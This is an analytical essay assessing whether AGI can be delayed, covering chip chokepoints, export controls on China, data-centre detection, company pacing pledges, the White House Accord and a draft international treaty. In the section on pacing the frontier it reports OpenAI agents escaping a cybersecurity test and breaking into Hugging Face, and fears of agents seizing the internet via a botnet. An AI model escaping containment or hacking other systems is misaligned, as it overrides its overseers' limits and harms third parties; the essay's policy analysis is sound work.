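Economic rewards explain much of the current speed of AI development, since nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without expecting a return. They are less useful for predicting whether people will pursue a technology at all. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or left undeveloped because of concerns about safety or ethics, including human cloning and geoengineering.

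Some valuable technologies go undeveloped for years even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. That seems right about the speed of development, but penicillin was eventually developed, so it doesn't show that a valuable technology can stay undeveloped for good.

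About ten companies are close to the frontier and enormous sums are already committed, so neglect is very unlikely to hold back AGI now. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for the near future, because without some restraint somebody will almost certainly try to build AGI. The premise is less secure over decades, since people's desire to build AGI depends on what they expect to gain, and a serious accident or strict liability could change those expectations. Until they change, governments that wanted to prevent AGI would have to restrain companies that still wanted to build it.

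## Control of the chip supply

Governments that wanted to stop companies from building AGI could try to cut off their supply of chips. Some steps in making the best AI chips are chokepoints because only one or a few firms can perform them. The fifth premise of the argument for inevitability is that controlling these chokepoints cannot hold determined builders back indefinitely.

### From design to data centre

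Chip design has more competitors than the other specialised steps. NVIDIA leads, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips in large numbers. The Substrate's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also lists Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese designers. Newcomers find the software that runs the chips harder to match than the chips themselves. Huawei first released its own software in 2018, and Epoch AI still puts it years behind NVIDIA's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. US export law covers the American designers, while Huawei is under the Chinese government's authority.

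A factory then prints the design onto silicon with a lithography machine, which projects a pattern of light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that lasers in these machines hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000°C plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. A machine weighs up to 180 tons and costs about $250 million. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV did not appear until 2019.

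A rival would also have to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss, for example, makes the optics and works only with ASML. The Dutch government decides which countries ASML may sell to. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Dutch to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there.

Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. ASML has about 99% of the market for immersion machines and Nikon of Japan has the rest. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times, a factory can use these machines to make "7-nanometre" chips, a generation that the Taiwanese company TSMC began producing in 2018.

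TSMC is the world's leading chip manufacturer and now makes 2-nanometre chips. Its main rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The Substrate estimates that China's SMIC, founded in 2000, is three to five years behind TSMC. Taiwan has direct authority over TSMC, but the United States also has power over it. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in September 2020.

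An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The leading Chinese maker, CXMT, began in 2016 and is three to four years behind these companies.

Packaging joins the processor and memory with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC does this for NVIDIA. Packaging is a weaker chokepoint than lithography because Chinese firms have assembled chips for decades and can legally import much of the equipment for the newest methods.

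Many companies could build a data centre if they had the chips, money and electricity. The largest now under construction should be finished in 2027 or 2028. The government of the country where a data centre stands, usually the United States, has power over it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

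### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Chips are physical goods and can't be sent over the internet. One of NVIDIA's B300 chips costs roughly $40,000, and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so a large purchase is hard to hide. Aguirre argues that governments could verify and enforce limits on computation through the handful of companies that make AI hardware, and that these companies could build some of the limits into the chips.

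Buyers also have to keep buying chips, because a company that lost access to new ones would soon fall far behind those that could still buy them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips sold in the last two years would provide 84% of all the computing power ever sold.

Large data centres are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, building permits and company statements, and often estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. In November 2026 it put the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. San Diego uses about 800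 megawatts on average. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a giant data centre.

Smaller sites are harder to find, especially those that use less than 100 megawatts. This is a serious gap because modern chips provide so much computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million, or about 1,200 per megawatt. At that density, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 120,000. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had only about 100,000 in September 2024.

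### What export controls have done to China

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In 2022, the Biden administration imposed much broader controls to try to cut all of China off from advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands also restricted exports of some DUV machines, and the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

These controls have held back Chinese hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million. NVIDIA's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030.

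One reason is that SMIC has no EUV machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for its Rubin chips. Memory is a more immediate problem. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

The controls have also had gaps. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024, before the new rules took effect. Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of processors from TSMC through another company. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines stockpiled before the restrictions. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticises the bans that applied only to named companies, which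 let other Chinese firms legally buy the same equipment.

Nobody knows how much hardware smugglers have brought into China. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled AI chips is somewhat higher than those of two other groups, though the ranges overlap. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally allow. Smuggled memory probably matters less. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that it will go into about 80,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply it with, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

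Governments can also loosen controls, and a single U.S. decision could undo years of restrictions on China. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip NVIDIA had been selling in China, NVIDIA's official exports there paused and Huawei became the country's largest source of AI compute. NVIDIA later prepared to sell China the more powerful H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

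Chinese AI seems to have been delayed much less than Chinese chips. Huawei's chips are years behind NVIDIA's, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference with foreign chips, efficient methods and distillation. Without the controls, they might have caught up or taken the lead, so the controls may have achieved more than the present gap between models suggests.

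### China's attempt to build a second supply chain

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had copied the company's designs and used some components from old ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

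Since then, China's clearest progress has been with the older technology. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compared the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines need more testing, and Potkin's source said they were still far from matching ASML's.

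In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source produces only 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. A complete machine also needs optics, software and much else. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls were pointless.

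The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate how long China would need to reach 5-nanometre production. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC produced the first 5-nanometre chips 23 years later, in 2020. The same interval would take China to 2038 if it began in earnest in 2015, or to 2044 if it began in 2021. A second estimate starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which resembles machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometre production, which would take China to between 2037 and 2039. The same methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for mass production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese DUV machines.

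The forecast relies on the history of a single company, so the true dates could easily fall outside these ranges. China might go faster because it knows which approach worked, whereas ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin. China can also hire ASML's former engineers, spend public money without expecting a profit and use AI to do some of the work. But its suppliers have much less experience. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even the older DUV machines need, and they have barely started on coatings for EUV.

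China wanted its own lithography industry long before 2022. It founded a company to build DUV machines in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. Lithography machines improve mainly through use in working factories, but China's chipmakers preferred ASML's machines and had no reason to test Chinese ones. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic machine in its factory. By restricting sales of foreign machines, the export controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked, and sales of Chinese etching and cleaning equipment have already surged as a result. The controls have slowed China for now but made it more likely to eventually do without ASML.

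Preventing AGI would require keeping China from making enough chips to develop it, and China could make enough without ever catching up with NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese-made memory and no EUV machines. That is almost as much computing power as Colossus 2 has now. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million in 2030. That would still be a small share of NVIDIA's output, but it might be plenty for AGI.

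### Using the chokepoints on everyone

Export controls on China leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford. The controls may affect who builds AGI first, but they do little to stop it from being built. A worldwide halt would require the countries that control the chokepoints in chip production to give up the chips they deny to China, and the United States would lose the most.

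In theory, even a country as small as the Netherlands could disrupt advanced chip production by stopping ASML from selling and servicing EUV machines, which nobody could replace for many years. But this would cripple one of the most valuable Dutch companies, and the United States could retaliate. ASML's light sources, for instance, come from Cymer, an American company that it bought in 2013. Taiwan and South Korea have similar power over processors and memory, but both depend on the United States for their defence. Other countries therefore have few practical ways to use these chokepoints to stop the United States from developing AGI, while it has several ways to stop them.

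Stopping the sale of new lithography machines would not stop chip production either, because ASML has already shipped hundreds. The factories that use those machines also make chips for phones and other products. To prevent AI chip production, governments would have to close the factories, which would damage most of the economy, or put inspectors inside them to check that they were not making AI chips.

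### The chips that already exist

The world also has a large stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. NVIDIA's expected output for the year would bring the total to at least 38 million. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to work other than frontier AI. Inspectors therefore could not find all these chips by watching a few laboratories. If 1% of the 38 million went missing, whoever held them would have 380,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times as many as the largest data centre had in September 2024.

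People often say that AI chips last only a few years, partly because better ones replace them. Epoch AI found that about four years after its introduction, a generation of NVIDIA chips usually provides less than half of the computing power of all NVIDIA chips. This happens because sales of newer chips grow so fast, and the old chips may still work well. If nobody could make new chips, the old ones would remain the best available, and only physical wear would reduce the stock.

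How quickly chips wear out is disputed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that they generally last several years, and that many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. If half of the remaining chips failed every four years, a stock of 38 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 1.2 million after twenty years, roughly the size of Colossus 2. But if better algorithms made training 19% more efficient each year, those surviving chips could train as capable a model as the whole stock can now. The slowest rate of progress in the earlier cost calculations is slightly faster, at 20% a year.

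Waiting for chips to wear out is not a reliable way to prevent AGI. Governments would have to find most of the existing chips and lock them up, destroy them or limit what they could run.

### How long control of chips alone could hold

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that the narrow supply chain gives governments real leverage. But he warns that compute that escapes control becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, and that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. How long control could last therefore depends on how much compute AGI needs, how much can escape detection and how quickly algorithms improve.

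If China stayed outside the arrangement, control would probably fail by about 2030. By then, Huawei could have enough chips for several sites the size of Colossus 2, even without EUV machines. This estimate assumes that AGI needs no more compute than those sites would provide, that Huawei fixes its software and that China wants to build AGI. If AGI needed a hundred times as much compute as Colossus 2 can provide, control could last several years longer.

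The table shows what might happen if every country that makes advanced chips took part. It assumes that nobody can make AI chips in secret and that inspectors find every data centre above a certain size. A hidden project fills a single site just below that size with 2026 chips and trains for as long as an openly built site would have.

| Compute AGI would need today | Largest site inspectors miss | Years until AGI fits, if efficiency improves 10× a year | 2× a year | 1.35× a year |
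|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Colossus 2 | 100 megawatts | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Ten Colossus 2s | 100 megawatts | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| One Colossus 2 | 1 megawatt | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Ten Colossus 2s | 1 megawatt | 4 | 13 | 31 |

The first two rates are Ho's best guess and low estimate, and the third is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for very small training runs. The two slower rates are more plausible under a real halt, because it would also slow research on algorithms.

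Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. A hidden project might not know the best methods, and spies or informers might expose it even if satellites did not. The skills needed to make advanced chips might also be lost during a long halt. But a hidden project could train for longer than a public one, or link several small sites together. It could also succeed much sooner if AGI needs less compute than Colossus 2 already has. This is quite possible, given how close many forecasters think AGI is.

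The middle two rows and the two slower rates give a range of 7 to 23 years, which seems a reasonable guess for the delay from worldwide control of chips with no limits on research. Better inspection would help, since each tenfold cut in the size of site that inspectors miss adds about three years at the twofold rate and eight at the slowest. But many ordinary companies could already build a one-megawatt site, and inspectors cannot keep lowering the limit tenfold indefinitely. The fifth premise therefore looks sound if governments rely on chips alone. Worldwide control of chips could still delay AGI by a decade or more if the United States and China both accepted it and inspectors could find small sites as well as large ones.

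## Restraint by companies and national governments

Controls on chips work only if governments are willing to use them. Until they are, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how fast to go. The sixth premise of the argument for inevitability is that neither companies nor national governments will restrain themselves for long. In 2026, several of them said they would restrain themselves, and some did for a while.

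### The call to pace the frontier

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei responded on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

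Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
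3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weaker ones available then. He believed that with current models, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If every company adopted pacing, AGI might arrive later and more safely, but pacing is not meant to prevent it.

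### Who agreed and who objected

Altman agreed the same day in a post promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours. The heads of four leading American developers therefore endorsed slowing down almost at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competitors cannot even discuss it.

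Endorsing it required little commitment, however. President Trump rejected pacing almost immediately, and five days after the essay appeared, Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had spoken up for it since.

Karpf welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report that the company has broken a promise, but cannot punish it.

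Trent suspected a commercial motive. He thought the word "frontier" protects the companies that are already ahead. He may be right, but a delay lasts just as long whatever the motive. His suspicion matters more for deciding who should check compliance, because a company that slowed down for selfish reasons would want its rivals to slow down more than it did.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He added that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, there is no clear reason to assume the United States would still control it. His question matters because fear of a Chinese lead is the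 main limit on how far American companies say they are willing to slow down.

### What the companies did

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI had made a larger sacrifice. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI gave up a major product in the middle of a race, though no law required it to. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted only weeks.

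Withholding a model also restrains its release more than its development. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model kept inside the company can still do AI research. Withholding it might even speed that research up, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. But rivals can't distil a model that hasn't been released, so withholding probably slows the followers more than the leader.

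Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI, the leading developer, by weeks to months. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and so cause no overall delay. This makes it easier to persuade companies and governments to accept pacing. But if Parrack is right, pacing of this kind would not postpone AGI and might even bring it forward.

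### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the signatories accepted for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

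1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

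The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the pact lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories also disagreed about its significance. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

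None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. A company could comply with all of them and still build AGI. If an auditor found a serious problem, the accord could delay a particular model, but only if the company's own board insisted on fixing the problem. A signatory that left would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which partly answers Karpf. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to leave American states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness,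 even when they comply with the legislation.

The speed limit is probably the most important of these for the timing of AGI. Most forecasts that AGI will arrive soon assume that AI will speed up its own development, so a law that prevented this could delay AGI much more than requiring a month of testing before each release would.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

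These reasons mostly concern whether a pause is desirable. The first is a good argument against an American pause that China ignored, but it doesn't apply to a pause that both countries observed. The second is an argument against waiting forever, but a much weaker one against waiting ten years if that would greatly reduce the danger. Whether a long pause is desirable therefore depends on the third. A long pause would waste AGI's benefits if moderate care is enough to make it safe, but otherwise those benefits may never arrive.

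The writer Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the third reason in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that competent, fairly cautious companies can make the risks very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence.

Mowshowitz also criticizes what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic's careful practices are supposed to attract talented people and so push other companies to adopt the same practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.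 Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still lead by example, though with less influence. Mowshowitz concludes that encouraging better practices doesn't justify intensifying the race to superintelligence if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

Amodei could answer that a company in second place has less influence over its rivals and the government. That seems true, but nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose, or how much its lead speeds up other companies.

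Keeping his promise to stop if safety proved impossible would also do little by itself. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic's withdrawal would matter mainly as a warning, because governments might find it hard to let the other companies continue if the one with the most to gain stopped and explained why.

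### What governments did

The US government restrained frontier models twice in June. First, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

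The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, but it showed that the government can take a leading model off the market without waiting for Congress. If AGI is a year or two away, that speed matters a great deal. But both measures restrict only release, so a company can keep training while it waits. A 30-day review of every model would delay each release by a month, but the delays would not accumulate unless companies also had to stop work on the next model.

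The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that developers could not legally complete every step but the last. This is a sensible way to write a ban, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, but it also makes the ban very broad. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use.

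The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is close to Amodei's speed limit, so it may have a better chance of passing than the full ban.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. These rules would restrain the spread of Chinese AI but leave Chinese companies free to develop it, so they would do little to postpone AGI. They might slightly reduce the number of countries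 that could build AGI.

| Measure | What it restrains | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release framework | Release of top American models | Up to 30 days for each model | Companies refuse to take part, or a president revokes the order |
| Forced withdrawal in June | Use of two Anthropic models | 19 days | Already over |
| White House Accord | How companies oversee their models | As long as the signatories choose | Signatories stop complying |
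| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development in the United States | Not in force | If passed, repeal by Congress |
| China's draft export controls | Export of 23 technologies | Not final; exporters must register in advance until then | A decision by the Chinese government |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would directly stop anyone in the United States from developing AGI, and it is the one furthest from taking effect.

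### A president's changing position

The American measures already in use depend heavily on the president, whose position changed several times in the autumn. Trump at first rejected pacing as a gift to China. Grech recounts that on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the accord. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

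In early November Trump said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

Trump went from dismissing the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, which suggests that political opposition to restraint is less fixed than it looked in September. His shift also shows that restraint could easily disappear if it rests on one person's judgement. Trump and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both support American restraint only if the US stays ahead of China.

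### The limit set by the next developer

American restraint alone can delay AGI only until the next developer would build it. If the US government accepts Amodei's condition that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", it can slow its own companies only until a Chinese developer is about to overtake them. If it rejects the condition and keeps holding them back, the Chinese developer builds AGI instead.

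That date can be later than the present gap between models suggests. Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 versus 0.5 times China's total compute). Parrack also estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

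Suppose American companies would build AGI in 12 months at full speed, and the best Chinese company is six months behind. If the Chinese company moves as fast as the American ones, it needs 18 months, so an American halt delays AGI by six months. If it moves at 1/1.9 of their speed, it needs about 34 months, so the delay is about 22 months. The table also covers the case where spies steal the best American model on the first day of the halt.

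| Chinese starting point | Same speed as American companies | 1/1.9 of their speed |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind | 6 months' delay | 22 months' delay |
| Has stolen the best American model | None | 11 months' delay |

The starting figures are only illustrative, but the calculation shows why Parrack considers security so important. He warns that the American lead is nearly illusory if China can steal models or research secrets, and that the companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state.

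A halt might also slow the follower. *America First*, an essay on competition with open models, speculates that tools for pacing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere, since their developers would have less to distil. Stricter export controls could slow them further. Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China, and Anthropic has argued that democracies should protect their lead in compute. With these measures, an American halt might last a few years, until China had enough chips of its own.

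Milder rules would barely affect the American lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. This is a strong argument against the claim that the United States cannot regulate AI without losing the race, but it also implies that such regulation would do little to delay AGI.

Restraint by China alone would achieve even less, because American companies are already ahead. The sixth premise therefore seems right about restraint by companies or countries acting separately. In 2026 the companies held back particular models for weeks, but none stopped trying to build better ones. A national ban could last much longer, but it would delay AGI only until the next country caught up. A longer delay would require the United States and China to hold back together, which is what most advocates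 of a pause want.

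## International agreement and its verification

The seventh premise of the argument for inevitability is that states cannot reach, verify and maintain an international agreement. To postpone AGI for long, such an agreement would have to include more than the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

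### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty article by article. It is aimed at superintelligence, but they want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so it would postpone AGI too. The draft sets four limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training run in writing and check that it uses only permitted techniques.
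- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. Under these limits, people could keep using those models but not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

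The draft would also require governments to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a site open to inspection. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside these sites, because it would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track the chips.

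Better algorithms would gradually make these limits useless, so the draft bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on training methods that spread the computation across unmonitored sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. Members could respond to violators with sanctions, then with cyberattacks and the seizure of chips, and as a last resort with military strikes. These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

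One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once models could do so, an agreement would also have to control how people ran them, which would require more invasive inspection. Claude Opus 5.5 now chooses AI experiments more efficiently than human experts, so a treaty signed today would need rules on running models, which the draft mostly lacks.

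### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

Aguirre proposes much looser caps. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any model's output, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. The first cap is 1,000 times the MIRI limit and exceeded the compute used in any training run when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would make up that 1,000-fold difference in about six years.

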